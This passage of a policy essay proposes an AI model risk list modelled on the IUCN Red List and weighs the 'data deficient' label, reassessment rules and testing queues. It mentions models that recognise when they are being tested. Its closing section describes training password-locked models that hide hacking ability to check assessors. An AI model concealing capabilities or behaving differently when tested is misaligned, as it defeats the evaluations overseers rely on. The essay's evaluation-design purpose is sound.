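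But the EU duty applies only to models in the upper level, so nobody has to run the tests that would reveal whether a model below the compute threshold is unusually capable for its size. This gap resembles the old American Catch-22. A cheap screening test for models somewhat below the threshold would help.

### Objections to a precautionary default

**Small developers could not afford the testing.** Anthropic could easily pay for a $5 million test that would ruin a start-up. The chemicals programmes suggest two remedies. REACH requires less data on chemicals sold in small quantities, and the Commission found that its lighter requirements for new substances below 10 tonnes a year had encouraged companies to develop them. In the American voluntary programme, companies formed 103 consortia to share the work, and 81% of the chemicals in their test plans belonged to groups of similar substances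 within which data could be shared.

An AI rule could likewise let derivatives of one open-weight model share test results if their further training was minor. It should scale the duty to the model's likely capability, using proxies such as the Epoch index, rather than to the company's revenue, as New York does, because a small company can release a very capable model, especially by building on someone else's. Under the decision rule, expensive tests are hard to justify for a weak model. In the example above, even a perfect test is worth less than $400,000 if the probability of high danger is 0.1%.

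**It would restrict many harmless models.** This is probably true. If restricted models have a 10% probability of high danger, nine in ten would not need the restrictions, and the reassessed pilot whales show that an assumption of danger can be wrong even when there were good reasons for it. How much harm this does depends on how broad the restrictions are. A model that is data deficient only in biology should get biology safeguards, and its users should still be able to write software with it. Verified researchers could also apply for fuller access, as they can for Mythos 5.2.

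Restrictions could last a long time when nobody has a reliable test, as is the case for most loss-of-control entries. They would apply to all three Anthropic models among the five example entries. In these cases, the restrictions might be close monitoring and limits on the systems a model can reach without human approval, which are worth having anyway if a model's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. Taking every such model off the market would be much harder to justify.

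**It would be unfair to open models.** Under the proposed rule, a closed model could go on sale at once while an equally capable open one waited for tests. Supporters of open models can also point out that publishing the weights is the best way to get a model tested, since anyone can then examine it. This is a real advantage, but it comes only after the weights are published, which can't be undone. A developer could get most of the benefit by first giving the weights to various independent testers and selling access through its own servers in the meantime.

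The objection is stronger when a similar open model is already available. Anyone who wanted to misuse the new model could use the old one, so withholding the new one would prevent little harm. *L* would then be small, and the rule might not justify a delay. The new model's tier should stay the same, but its restrictions can reasonably be lighter if the developer tests both models and shows that the existing one is about as capable in the domain where evidence is missing.

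## Whether the label makes people complacent

Many users of an AI list, such as a hospital choosing a model or a journalist comparing two companies, would not be bound by any rule about how to treat the label, so what they did would depend on how they understood the words "data deficient".

Conservationists have made three complaints about the Red List's "Data Deficient" label. They say that readers take it to mean a species is safe, that institutions give labelled species less protection, and that assessors use it to avoid difficult decisions. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a government might understand that the label doesn't mean a species is safe and still spend its money on species known to be threatened, such as tigers.

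### Whether readers take it for "safe"

IUCN worries about this complacency. Its official criteria tell readers not to treat Data Deficient and Not Evaluated species as non-threatened, and add that it may be appropriate to give them, especially Data Deficient species, as much attention as threatened ones until someone can assess them. IUCN's *Guidelines for Appropriate Uses of Red List Data* also warns planners not to assume they can develop a site just because Red List maps show no threatened species there.

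These warnings show that IUCN expects people to make this mistake, but there is little evidence of how many do. Claerhoudt cites Parsons, who was arguing for a new name, for the claim that the label is commonly confused with Least Concern. Undark wrote that lawmakers can read the label as "not threatened", or put off acting until more information arrives. Nori and Loyola (2015), in *On the Worrying Fate of Data Deficient Amphibians*, complain that conservation policies ignore these species or treat them like species at low risk. None of the three sources surveyed readers about what they thought the label meant.

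However, specialists have sometimes described the categories in ways that make unknown risk look like low risk, and a busy official could easily make the same mistake. IUCN's guide to appropriate uses says that the Red List has eight categories but names only seven. It omits Least Concern and puts Data Deficient last, straight after Near Threatened, where a reader would expect the safest category. A research paper on the label's effects describes the categories as ranging from "not evaluated" to "extinct", which puts unassessed species at the safe end of a scale they don't belong on.

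### Whether institutions give labelled species less protection

The Convention on Migratory Species (CMS) is Claerhoudt's main example. Its Appendix I gives strict protection to endangered species, and Appendix II covers species that would benefit from international agreements. In guidelines its member governments adopted again in March 2026, CMS (2026) states that considering a Data Deficient species for Appendix I "would be exceptional". Claerhoudt argues that this wording implies such species are unlikely to be threatened.

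That reading seems too strong. Vulnerable species are threatened by definition, yet the same guidelines say that governments would not normally consider them for Appendix I either, unless newer information shows that their status is getting worse. The treaty allows an Appendix I listing only when reliable evidence indicates that the species is endangered. A Data Deficient species usually fails that test because the evidence is missing, regardless of how people interpret the label.

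The guidelines treat Data Deficient species more favourably than Least Concern species for Appendix II listing. Species classed as Near Threatened or at higher risk are eligible for consideration, and governments judge a proposal for a Data Deficient species on its merits. The guidelines do not offer either route to Least Concern species. They also say that when a species' status is uncertain, governments should act in the best interest of its conservation and take measures in proportion to the anticipated risk. This precautionary clause is in tension with the word "exceptional", and the guidelines do not explain how to reconcile the two.

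A species with no Red List assessment may have an easier route to Appendix I than a Data Deficient one. Its supporters can submit equivalent information, and the guidelines do not call its listing exceptional. The label could therefore count against a species that would otherwise have had none, though the difference may be small in practice because governments must also consider any new information about a Data Deficient species.

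National laws can have the same effect even when nobody misreads the label. Cazalis and Santini point out that conservation legislation covers only formally threatened species, so it may leave out Data Deficient species that are in real danger. An AI list would have the same problem as soon as somebody used it to write a purchasing policy. "We do not buy models assessed high" allows every data deficient or untested model, while "We buy only models assessed low or intermediate" excludes them until someone makes an exception. The second wording is no harder to write, and I expect it would prevent more harm than any change to the label.

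The evidence on funding is harder to interpret. Bland, Bielby and colleagues (2017) state in *Toward reassessing data-deficient species* that global and local conservation priorities and funding schemes typically exclude Data Deficient species. Claerhoudt reports that programmes for these species receive substantially less funding. Akçakaya and colleagues say that major donors, including the Global Environment Facility, use Red List data to decide what to fund.

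Conservation funding does not match the threatened labels very closely. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guenard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years. Only about 6% of threatened species received any support, while 29% of the money went to species of Least Concern. HKU's summary of the study, *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), reports that 87% of the funding for reptiles went to the seven species of marine turtle. Neither source gives a figure for Data Deficient species. An obscure Data Deficient frog that receives no funding might well have received none even if assessors had listed it as Endangered.

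The evidence on protected land has a similar gap. Nori and Loyola compared the ranges of 1,545 Data Deficient amphibians with a map of the world's protected areas. On average, 81% of a species' range lay outside them, and 54% of the species had less than 1% of their range protected. These figures are worrying, but the study did not compare them with those for other amphibians, so it can't show that the label made a difference. The average share of a species' range that was protected, 19%, was higher than the share of the world's land that was protected at the time, which was very roughly 15%. Many of the species also have tiny known ranges, which tend to fall either wholly inside a protected area or wholly outside one.

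Leaving out Data Deficient species changes conservation plans. Trindade-Filho, de Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *How does the inclusion of Data Deficient species change conservation priorities*, planned networks of protected sites for amphibians in Brazil's Atlantic Forest with and without these species. Nori and Loyola report that the priority sites changed considerably. However, adding any large group of species could change which sites are chosen, and the comparison doesn't show which plan would save more amphibians.

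The complaint that the label makes institutions complacent has better support than the complaint that it makes readers complacent. Institutional complacency seems to come mostly from rules that require proof of danger, and clearer wording on the label would not change those rules.

### Whether scientists look harder at labelled species

The best evidence that the label doesn't make people complacent comes from *Science responses to IUCN Red Listing*, by Jarić, Roberts and colleagues (2017). They asked whether scientists published more about an animal species after IUCN listed it as Data Deficient or Critically Endangered.

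They took species that received either label between 2000 and 2010 and searched the Web of Science, a database of journal articles, for papers from 1996 to 2014 that mentioned each species' Latin name. Scientific publishing grew over those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown an increase in papers for almost any species. They therefore used a random sample of Least Concern species as a control, assuming that this label gives nobody a new reason to study a species.

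In their model, each species has a publication rate of *μ* before listing and *βμ* afterwards. *μ* varies by species, but all the species in a group share the same *β*. A *β* of 2 means that papers appeared twice as often after listing. They then shuffled the labels at random many times and calculated the *p* value as the proportion of shuffles that produced a larger gap between the labelled species and the controls than the real labels did.

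| Group | *β*, Data Deficient | *β*, Critically Endangered | *β*, Least Concern | *p*, Data Deficient | *p*, Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All species | 2.01 | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.002 | 0.210 |
| Birds | 5.68 | 2.48 | 1.61 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Amphibians | 4.20 | 1.48 | 1.48 | below 0.001 | 0.576 |
| Reptiles | 2.89 | 2.04 | 0.90 | below 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Fish | 1.97 | 1.60 | 1.41 | 0.018 | 0.368 |
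| Mammals | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 0.544 | 0.782 |
| Invertebrates | 2.19 | 1.85 | 1.34 | 0.140 | 0.386 |

Publication rates doubled after a Data Deficient listing and rose by about half for the controls. A Critically Endangered listing had no clear effect overall, though it did for birds and reptiles. Jarić and colleagues suggest that scientists may already have been studying some Critically Endangered animals, especially mammals, so heavily that a further rise was unlikely. They did not compare the two labels directly, so the study doesn't establish that a Data Deficient listing attracts more research than a Critically Endangered one.

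The result has important limits. The estimates of *β* come only from species that had at least one publication during the period, and most had none. Doubling a very low rate may also add only a paper or two. The search left out unpublished reports, which contain a lot of conservation work, and the researchers did not check for differences between regions.

Assessors call a species Data Deficient because they have found little information about it, so the label tends to go to species when little research is being published on them. Some of these species would have attracted more papers later anyway, which could account for part of the rise, and the control group can't remove this effect. On the other hand, the study dropped species that left the category within four years, which may have removed some of the cases where the label worked fastest.

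I think the label probably attracts some research, at least for birds, amphibians and reptiles, and there is little sign that it puts scientists off. The effect may be large in birds because BirdLife International, which coordinates the Red List's bird assessments, treats data deficient species as a high priority and actively looks for information on them, according to its *Data Deficient Species*. Invertebrates have far more species and far fewer specialists. An AI list would therefore need somebody whose job is to follow up data deficient entries and get those models tested.

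Publishing papers about a species also doesn't by itself protect it. Both findings could be right, since scientists may treat the label as a reason to study the species while officials treat it as a reason to wait.

### Whether assessors use it to avoid a hard call

Cazalis and Santini say assessors inflate the category by making poor use of indirect information, such as habitat loss, or by being more cautious than IUCN's guidelines require. To find species that could leave the category, they built a statistical model for 6,887 Data Deficient mammals, reptiles, amphibians, fishes, dragonflies and damselflies. It estimated each species' chance of getting a proper category if reassessed now. The chance was above one half for 1,907 of them, or 28%.

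Not all of these assessors were dodging a decision. For 624 species in the study, the chance had risen by more than 25 percentage points since the last assessment because new records and articles had appeared, so the original assessors may have been right at the time. The model also does not measure assessors' motives, so it cannot distinguish species labelled Data Deficient for lack of data from those given the label to avoid a decision.

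Assessors can shrink the category by making better use of indirect evidence. After they systematically tried to use all the indirect evidence on birds, only 47 species, about 0.4%, were still Data Deficient in 2022, compared with 29% of the dragonflies and damselflies in the study. No other group is likely to get that low, because birds are popular and well recorded. But the label's share of the whole Red List fell over a decade, which makes it unlikely that assessors were increasingly using it to avoid making a judgment.

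Hesitant IUCN assessors can also choose Near Threatened in some cases. IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) gives the example of a species with a best estimate of 2,000 mature individuals, where the true number could be as low as 1,000. The illustrative AI list has no such halfway category, so its assessors might be more tempted to use "data deficient" as one.

A list's managers could measure the problem fairly easily by having two assessors separately review the same sample of models, using the same evidence, and comparing how often each chooses "data deficient". If one used it for a tenth of the models and the other for half, the label would depend more on the assessor than on the model.

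### How people read silence

Economists have studied a closely related question about what buyers conclude when a seller says nothing about quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both argued in 1981 that buyers should assume the worst. To see why, suppose every model has a safety score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and each developer knows its score and can prove it at no cost.

If no developer published its score, buyers would guess the average, 3. A developer with a 5 would do better by publishing, so it publishes. The average of the unpublished scores then falls to 2.5, so a developer with a 4 publishes too. That lowers the average to 2, so developers with a 3 publish, followed by those with a 2. Only the 1s are left, and buyers can assume that any unpublished score is a 1.

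This argument assumes that every developer has a result to publish. If it held in practice, an AI list would hardly need a label for missing evidence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails when buyers think the seller may not have the information. Suppose half the developers have run no tests, and their models average 3. Developers whose models score 1 or 2 can now stay silent and pass as untested, while those with a 3 or more publish. The silent developers' models then average about 2.6, so a perfectly rational buyer would guess 2.6 for a model that its developer knows to be a 1.

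Separate labels for untested models and withheld results would stop developers from passing off tested models as untested, at least if an assessor can find out which developers have run tests. Preventing this is a better reason for the "results withheld" tag than keeping the categories tidy.

The argument also assumes that buyers think it through, and many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. Players revealed high numbers and kept quiet about low ones, but the guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

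Film studios seem to profit from the same mistake. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films, about 7% of which the studios had kept from critics before opening. Audiences rated these films lower, yet the films earned 20–30% more at the American box office than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Some filmgoers apparently did not ask why there were no reviews. Because this was not an experiment, unmeasured differences between the films could explain part of the extra revenue.

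Before American law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings generally carried them and most of the fattiest ones did not. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, found that the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels. If shoppers had already taken a missing label as a bad sign, they would have had little reason to switch.

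All three findings suggest that a blank space on an AI list would reassure people more than it should. Feedback helped in the laboratory, but users of AI will get very little of it. Moviegoers find out within two hours that a film is bad. A company could use a dangerous model for years without incident and conclude that the missing tests did not matter.

An official label can also obscure a bad result, as New York's restaurant grades show. Inspectors give restaurants an A, B or C. A restaurant that gets a B or C on reinspection may post a "Grade Pending" card until it has had a chance to contest the result. A diner who knows the rules can work out that the restaurant didn't get an A, but the card doesn't show this. If a developer disputes a finding of high risk, an AI list should show the high tier and note the dispute instead of labeling the model "data deficient".

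### Labels for insufficient evidence in medicine

Two health bodies have used labels much closer to "data deficient" for decades. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. Its Group 3 is "not classifiable", which under IARC's rules is not a finding of safety. About 500 of the roughly 1,000 agents it has evaluated are in that group.

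Many chemicals in Group 3 have hardly been studied, but the group also includes coffee. IARC moved coffee there in 2016, after reviewing more than 1,000 studies, because the evidence no longer supported its earlier classification as a possible cause of bladder cancer. Coffee drinkers could fairly sensibly take this as good news, but it would be a mistake to read an obscure dye's place in Group 3 the same way. IARC once had a Group 4 for agents that probably do not cause cancer, but it placed only one chemical there and has since dropped the group. Group 3 is now at the bottom of the scale, where a reader would look for the safest agents.

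The AI list's low tier might also stay nearly empty, as it was in the five example entries. If readers never see a model assessed as low risk, they could start to treat "data deficient" as the best available result.

In the 1990s, the US Preventive Services Task Force graded screening tests and other preventive care from A, for good evidence in favour of a service, to E, for good evidence against it. Insufficient evidence was graded C, in the middle, where it looked like a lukewarm recommendation. In 2001 the panel therefore took it off the scale and gave it a separate letter, I.

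The change did not give these services the same treatment as recommended ones. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private insurers to cover services graded A or B at no charge to the patient, but the requirement does not extend to services with an I statement. As in the CMS case, the rule requires proof, so services that lack it are treated like those the panel advises against, although nobody has confused the two grades.

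Doctors still have to decide what to do for their patients. *Update on the Methods of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to give them more help. Alongside an I statement, the panel would discuss how much illness the service might prevent, the harm it might do, its costs and what doctors currently do. An AI entry could likewise state what the model could do if it turned out to be dangerous, what precautions cost and how similar organisations are using the model.

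### What the label should be compared with

Some readers will misread any label, so "Data Deficient" should be judged by whether they would do better without it. Without the category, assessors would have to either leave the model off the list or choose a risk tier for it.

In this hypothetical example, 100 models have inconclusive test results, and 10 of them belong in the high tier. Readers either treat a model as safe or take precautions. The percentages below are invented.

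| What the list shows | Dangerous models treated as safe | Safe models treated with precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Every model assessed low | 10 | 0 |
| Every model assessed high | 0 | 90 |
| Nothing, and 80% of readers assume safety | 8 | 18 |
| "Data deficient", and 60% assume safety | 6 | 36 |
| "Data deficient", and 20% assume safety | 2 | 72 |

Most AI models currently have no label. Labeling them "Data Deficient" would lead people to miss fewer dangers if fewer people took the label to mean "safe" than assume an unlabeled model is safe. The disclosure experiments suggest that this condition is easy to meet, because people tend to assume the best when information isn't disclosed.

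Whether the label is worse than forcing assessors to choose a tier depends on which tier they would choose. The hypothetical Model B, tested only in a plain chat window, would have gone into the low tier at IUCN's suggested settings. An assessor who treated every such model that way would miss all 10 dangerous ones, so using the label could not miss more. This happened with the frogs that Scherz and colleagues studied, where a confident Least Concern listing had hidden species in trouble. If assessors would otherwise choose the high tier, using the label means missing some dangerous models but raising fewer false alarms.

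I think the label's main advantage, which the table leaves out, is that it lets readers decide based on how much they have to lose. A hospital can refuse a "data deficient" model that a novelist uses, whereas a forced tier gives both the same answer. Testers can also use the label to choose which models to test next, and the study of publication rates gives some reason to think they would.

### Wording, colour and placement

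No published experiment appears to have tested how people interpret missing safety information about an AI model. The nearest good evidence on wording is about medicines.

*Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) reports a randomised trial with 2,944 American adults. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, only one of which had been shown to reduce heart attacks, and between a new heartburn drug and one with a longer safety record. Some first read a short explanation of why these differences mattered.

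| Choice | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation plus advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Heartburn drug with the longer record | 34% | 53% | 53% |

A sentence or two of explanation made a real difference to participants' choices, and telling them what to ask for had no further effect. The choices were hypothetical and drugs are more familiar than AI models, so the effect on an AI list could be smaller. Almost half of participants still chose the newer heartburn drug after reading the explanation, so text alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

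For the AI list, the explanation could read: "Testers tried to measure this model's hacking ability and could not. It may be low or high." This is more direct than "data deficient", which could sound like a paperwork problem. Parsons's "Assume Threatened" is more forceful, but it is an instruction rather than a description of what assessors found, and the trial gives no reason to expect an instruction to work better.

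In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vaguer verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. This is relevant to the worry that also printing the plausible range would admit so much uncertainty that people would distrust the whole list. "5–55% of tasks" is therefore probably better to print than "results uncertain".

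There is less evidence on where to place the label, but the slips in IUCN's guide and the Task Force's old grade C both suggest that a list should use a separate column to show whether the evidence is adequate, rather than putting "data deficient" below "assessed low" or between two tiers. If a website lets buyers rank models from safest to most dangerous, it should show data deficient models in their own group, since any position in the ranking would be a claim about their risk.

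Choosing a colour for the label is mostly guesswork. The Red List uses grey for Data Deficient, green for Least Concern and red for Critically Endangered. Grey has the advantage of being outside the traffic-light sequence, but software also uses it to mark things a user can ignore. Amber would be worse, because readers would take it for the intermediate tier.

An experiment could settle much of this before a list is published. Researchers could ask people who buy software for hospitals, banks and government offices to approve or reject the same model under different entries: a blank, "data deficient", "data deficient" with the explanation and range, "assessed low" and "assessed high". About 360 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% approval. If buyers approved the model about as often under "data deficient" as under "assessed low", even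 with the explanation, it would be better to print "assessed high (unconfirmed)" and accept the false alarms.

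## Keeping entries current and moving them out of the category

Even a well-worded label misleads people once it is out of date. A model that was data deficient in March may have been well tested by June, and a model in the low tier may have become more capable because someone wrote better software for it to use.

### The Red List's rules of movement

IUCN moves a species to a more serious category without delay. The Montserrat oriole, a Caribbean bird, went from Near Threatened in 1994 to Critically Endangered in 2000, after volcanic eruptions destroyed two-thirds of its remaining habitat.

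Moving a species down takes longer because it must first go at least five years without meeting the criteria for its current category. The five years begin in the year the data show it stopped qualifying, even if that was before the previous assessment. If assessors cannot tell which year that was, they count from the current assessment. If the original listing was wrong, they don't have to wait five years and can correct it as soon as they have checked the species against all the criteria again.

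Assessors must also record whether each change of category was real or came from better knowledge. IUCN gives the example of two species that move from Endangered to Vulnerable when their estimated numbers rise from 150 to 400. In the first, the known population grew to 350 and biologists discovered another 50 animals. The growth alone took it past the threshold of 250, so the change is "genuine". In the second, the known population grew only to 200 and biologists discovered another 200. That change is attributed to new information, because the species should have been Vulnerable all along.

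Without these codes, species moved to a lower-risk category because of better fieldwork could appear to have recovered. *Improvements to the Red List Index* explains that analysts also revise the categories for earlier years when they learn more. The Ethiopian bush-crow moved to Endangered in 2005, but IUCN dates the change to 1994–2000, when the bird's decline first passed the threshold.

The Red List's rules make it slow to show conservation success. According to *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, a species can improve substantially without changing category, and one that does cross a threshold must still wait five years before moving to a lower-risk category.

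### The same rules for models

The rule for moving up works for AI without changes. If a tester shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, assessors should raise its tier immediately.

The five-year wait is too long for AI models, and it also doesn't suit the way their tiers change. A population can recover, but a fixed set of weights does not lose abilities, so a model's capability tier can fall only because assessors have learned something, for example that the test questions had leaked into its training data. Every downward move would therefore be a correction, which IUCN makes at once. Under that rule, a developer could lower a model's tier too easily with one favourable new test, so the AI list should require a second, independent tester to reproduce the result with the standard elicitation budget.

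Data deficient is not a level of danger, so leaving the category doesn't count as a move up or down, and assessors should assign a model a risk level as soon as they have the evidence. They should be stricter about moving models into the category. A model rated high should become data deficient only if assessors find a fault serious enough to invalidate the original evidence.

Upward moves are harder to classify. A score can rise because testers tried harder, which is new knowledge, or because better tools appeared, which is a real change in what people can do with the model. Testers can separate the two by retesting with the old tools.

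Suppose a model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks in January and 58% in June, above the 50% line for the high tier. With January's tools and June's better prompts, it solves 34%. The new tools account for the other 24 points, which alone would raise the January score to 54%, so the change is real. If the model had solved 52% with January's tools and June's prompts, it would already have belonged in the high tier in January. The change of tier would then come from new knowledge, and a trend chart should show the model as high from January.

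### What should trigger a reassessment

In its rules of procedure for 2017–2020, IUCN (2016) asks for a reassessment at least every ten years, and preferably every five, if resources permit. A model's abilities can rise within weeks, so an AI list should reassess models mainly in response to events.

| Event | What assessors should check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool or prompting method raises a similar model's score by 10 points | The same domain, for comparable models below the high tier |
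| Someone cheaply fine-tunes a model to do something dangerous | The original model |
| Someone finds a fault in a test | Every entry that relies on it |
| A harder test becomes available | Entries with the "test too easy" tag |
| Someone uses the model in a real attack | The relevant domain, at once |
| The developer plans to publish the weights | Every domain without a clear finding |
| Six months pass without any of these | Every domain below the high tier |

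The 10 points and the six months are judgement calls. Six months would usually give assessors at least one new risk report from Anthropic.

A sound finding of "assessed high" needs no expiry date, because the model's weights will keep the ability. A low rating becomes less reliable with age, because each new tool may let someone get more capability from the model.

### How far behind the Red List is

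IUCN's volunteers cannot reassess every species even once in ten years. Re:wild, a conservation organisation that helps run the list, reports in *One-fourth of IUCN Red List species assessments are out of date* that 26% of assessments were overdue. The list then covered about 160,000 species, so roughly 42,000 entries were out of date. It now covers about 180,000, and reassessing each one every ten years would take 18,000 assessments a year, not counting new species.

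Some of the most threatened groups have the oldest entries. *A global reptile assessment highlights shared conservation needs of tetrapods* found that 15% of reptile assessments were out of date in 2020, compared with 35% for turtles and 29% for crocodiles. Old entries probably understate the danger, because wildlife has generally continued to decline since assessors wrote them.

More volunteers would help, but full reassessments are slow even for popular animals. The latest one for birds took thousands of experts nine years, according to IUCN. New discoveries add to the work. Luedtke and colleagues report that nearly 400 newly described amphibians were waiting for a first assessment in December 2022.

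An AI list could fall behind just as easily. If it has *N* entries that each stay valid for *L* years, and assessors can redo *c* entries a year, the overdue share settles at:

1 − *cL*/*N*

With 200 models, a six-month limit and 300 reassessments a year, 25% of entries would be overdue. That is almost the same share as on the Red List, even though assessors would return to each model every eight months. New models would raise that share.

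An overdue entry should keep its tier and show its date. If the tier is low, the model should also come under the rules for data deficient models, because nobody has checked whether new tools have changed the answer. A developer that supplied its evidence on time should be exempt, or it would be penalized for the assessors' delays.

### How conservationists choose what to reassess

The backlog is so large that assessors need to know which Data Deficient species they could now place in another category. Cazalis and Santini built a model to estimate this. It uses the numbers of recorded sightings and published articles, armed conflict in the countries where the species lives and, for mammals, whether the species is active only at night. Sightings were among the three most useful predictors in every group. The first few sightings made a large difference, and the benefit levelled off after a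 few tens.

The method produces two numbers for each species. *p* is the chance that assessors could place it today, and *d* is how much that chance has risen since the last assessment. The priority score is:

1 − √(½ × [(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *d*)²])

For the dragonfly *Elattoneura campioni*, *p* rose from 0.06 to 0.54 as new records came in, giving it a score of 0.51. A species with the same *p* but no new information would score only 0.22.

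To stop this formula from favouring only common, safe species, the researchers give the maximum score of 1 to any species that has lost at least 20% of its habitat in ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. They found 112 such species, including the bat *Hypsugo vordermanni*, which lost 31% of its forest and might qualify as Vulnerable.

When IUCN later reassessed 180 of the ranked species, those that left the category had an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.24 for those that stayed. The scores were most predictive for amphibians and barely predictive for fish. The assessors had not seen the scores, so the result shows that the ranking has some predictive value, but not that using it would move more species out of the category.

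Hayward and colleagues compared the number of Data Deficient species in different countries with the predictions of a model based on factors such as a country's size, latitude and number of species. Thailand has 607, while the model predicted 181. India has 633, fewer than the predicted 736, which the researchers link to its long tradition of recording natural history.

They estimate that, across 161 countries, ten times as much conservation funding was associated with about 12% more Data Deficient species, other things being equal. They had expected funding to reduce the number. They suggest that the money is not filling the gaps in knowledge, or that it pays for discovering and describing new species. Biases in the data could also explain the result.

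The second explanation could also apply to AI. The "data deficient" category could grow because the list was working, since money for testing would move some models into it from "not evaluated".

Hayward and colleagues also cite an estimate that research in protected areas covering just 0.36% of the world's land could help gather information on 42% of Data Deficient species. In AI, a few research projects may similarly inform many entries. For example, a reliable way to test models that recognise when they are being tested could settle many loss-of-control entries at once, so funders should compare the cost of developing one with that of testing models one by one.

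### A testing queue for models

The AI list could rank models by how much harm a prompt test might prevent for each dollar spent:

priority = *R* × *h* × *w* × *s* / *C*

*R* is the model's reach, in millions of expected users. *h* is the chance that the model belongs in the high tier, estimated from proxies. *w* measures reversibility as the share of preventable harm that could no longer be prevented if the test waited three months. *s*, which is taken from the species queue, is the chance that the test will settle the question. *C* is the cost in millions of dollars.

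Here are three hypothetical models with invented numbers:

| Model | *R* | *h* | *w* | *s* | *C* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: open-weight model due for release next month | 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.24 |
| E: popular closed chatbot | 100 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 |
| G: small open-weight model, already public | 1 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0009 |

Model F comes first, although it has a tenth as many users as Model E, because a test after its release would come too late to withhold the weights. Model G has a low *w* because its weights are already public, so a bad result could lead to a warning but not a recall.

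F's place ahead of E is not very secure. If F's estimated chance of belonging in the high tier, based on proxies, were 4% instead of 10%, E would narrowly go first. Model G would stay last after any reasonable change to a single number, so its exact values matter little to the order.

Multiplying by the number of users is also questionable for biological weapons, where one malicious user might be enough. If the formula omits reach, F's priority is 24 times E's, and E is barely ahead of G.

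Two exceptions seem sensible. Assessors should first test any model that someone has used in a real attack, much as habitat loss overrides the species formula. They should also spend perhaps a tenth of the budget on randomly chosen models. Otherwise nobody would test models like G, and a mistake in the estimates of *h* could go unnoticed for years.

### Who would do the assessing

The Red List depends on unpaid work. IUCN's *Species Survival Commission (SSC) Report 2021–2025* (2025) lists 10,917 members in its volunteer network, while the central Red List Unit received about $918,000 in grants over the period. In a project evaluated by IUCN (2026), more than 1,000 volunteers produced more than 2,000 assessments. The project spent $1.8 million, some of it on other work, so each assessment cost about $900 at most.

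Volunteers could not test frontier models this cheaply, because the tests need computing power and the developer's cooperation. The candidates for the job have different weaknesses:

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUCN's volunteers | Any data they can find | Separate reviewers and signed declarations of interest | Many people, little money |
| Government AI institutes | Whatever developers agree to, sometimes for less than a week | No product to sell, but governments may want their AI industry to succeed | Suited to sensitive tests, though AISI had to pause some of its own in 2026 |
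| Independent evaluators | Sometimes confidential documents as well as the model | Developers can refuse access or redact findings | Some reviews are fairly lightweight |
| Developers | Complete | A direct financial interest in the result | The most staff and computing power for their own models |

An AI list could divide the work as IUCN does. At IUCN, contributors supply data, assessors apply the criteria, and at least one named reviewer who did neither job checks whether the assessors interpreted the data correctly and handled uncertainty properly. The reviewer does not repeat the fieldwork. For AI models, developers could be contributors but never assessors. An independent evaluator could assign the category and a government institute could review it, or the other way round. The institutes should probably run the most sensitive weapons tests themselves.

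Assessors would also need continued access to old versions of a model. Charnock and colleagues recommend this so that outsiders can repeat a test after a newer model replaces the one they tested. Without it, a developer could retire a data deficient model from its servers and nobody could ever settle the entry, even if copies of the weights had been stolen. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work with several companies could carry know-how from one to another, so their contracts would have to cover this risk.

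Developers will dispute some placements. Anyone can petition IUCN to change a listing, but only by arguing from the criteria and the evidence, not on political or economic grounds. The two sides get four months to reach agreement and, if they fail, another four to submit written cases of up to eight pages. With the initial checks, about nine months can pass before the committee has both cases. That is too slow for a model that may soon have a successor. Two weeks for each stage would be more suitable, with the existing tier remaining in force during the dispute.

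### Checking the list itself

A high risk rating for an AI model would be hard to refute if the developer responded by restricting access, because the restriction might have prevented the harm. Similarly, a threatened species may survive because it was listed.

The Red List's tests on past extinctions avoid this problem by leaving out species that anyone had publicly declared threatened at the time. Akçakaya and colleagues also describe tests on simulated species, in which researchers model a population over many years, classify it early in the simulation and then see whether it dies out. The criteria classified the species that died out as threatened long before they disappeared.

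The category rules could be tested on past AI models if the outcome checked were a later discovery about a model's abilities rather than a catastrophe. Assessors would place each model in a tier using only the evidence available at a set date, such as the day of its release. Researchers would then compare the placement with the abilities that better tools later elicited from the same weights. If many models placed in the low tier turned out to belong higher, the rules for the low tier would be too lax. The organisers should use obscure models and hide their names, since assessors will remember how the famous ones turned out.

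The closest equivalent of a simulated species would be a model in which researchers had planted an ability. They could train 20 models to solve hacking tasks only when the prompt contains a password, and mix them with 20 similar models that can't solve the tasks at all. Assessors who didn't know the password would then try to place all 40. Suppose they put 3 of the 20 capable models in the low tier, 9 in the high tier and 8 in data deficient. The rate of dangerous errors, meaning capable models placed in the low tier, would be 15%. The 8 would count as a partial success, because the assessors had noticed that the evidence was inadequate. The test would include the harmless models because assessors could otherwise get a perfect score by rating everything high.

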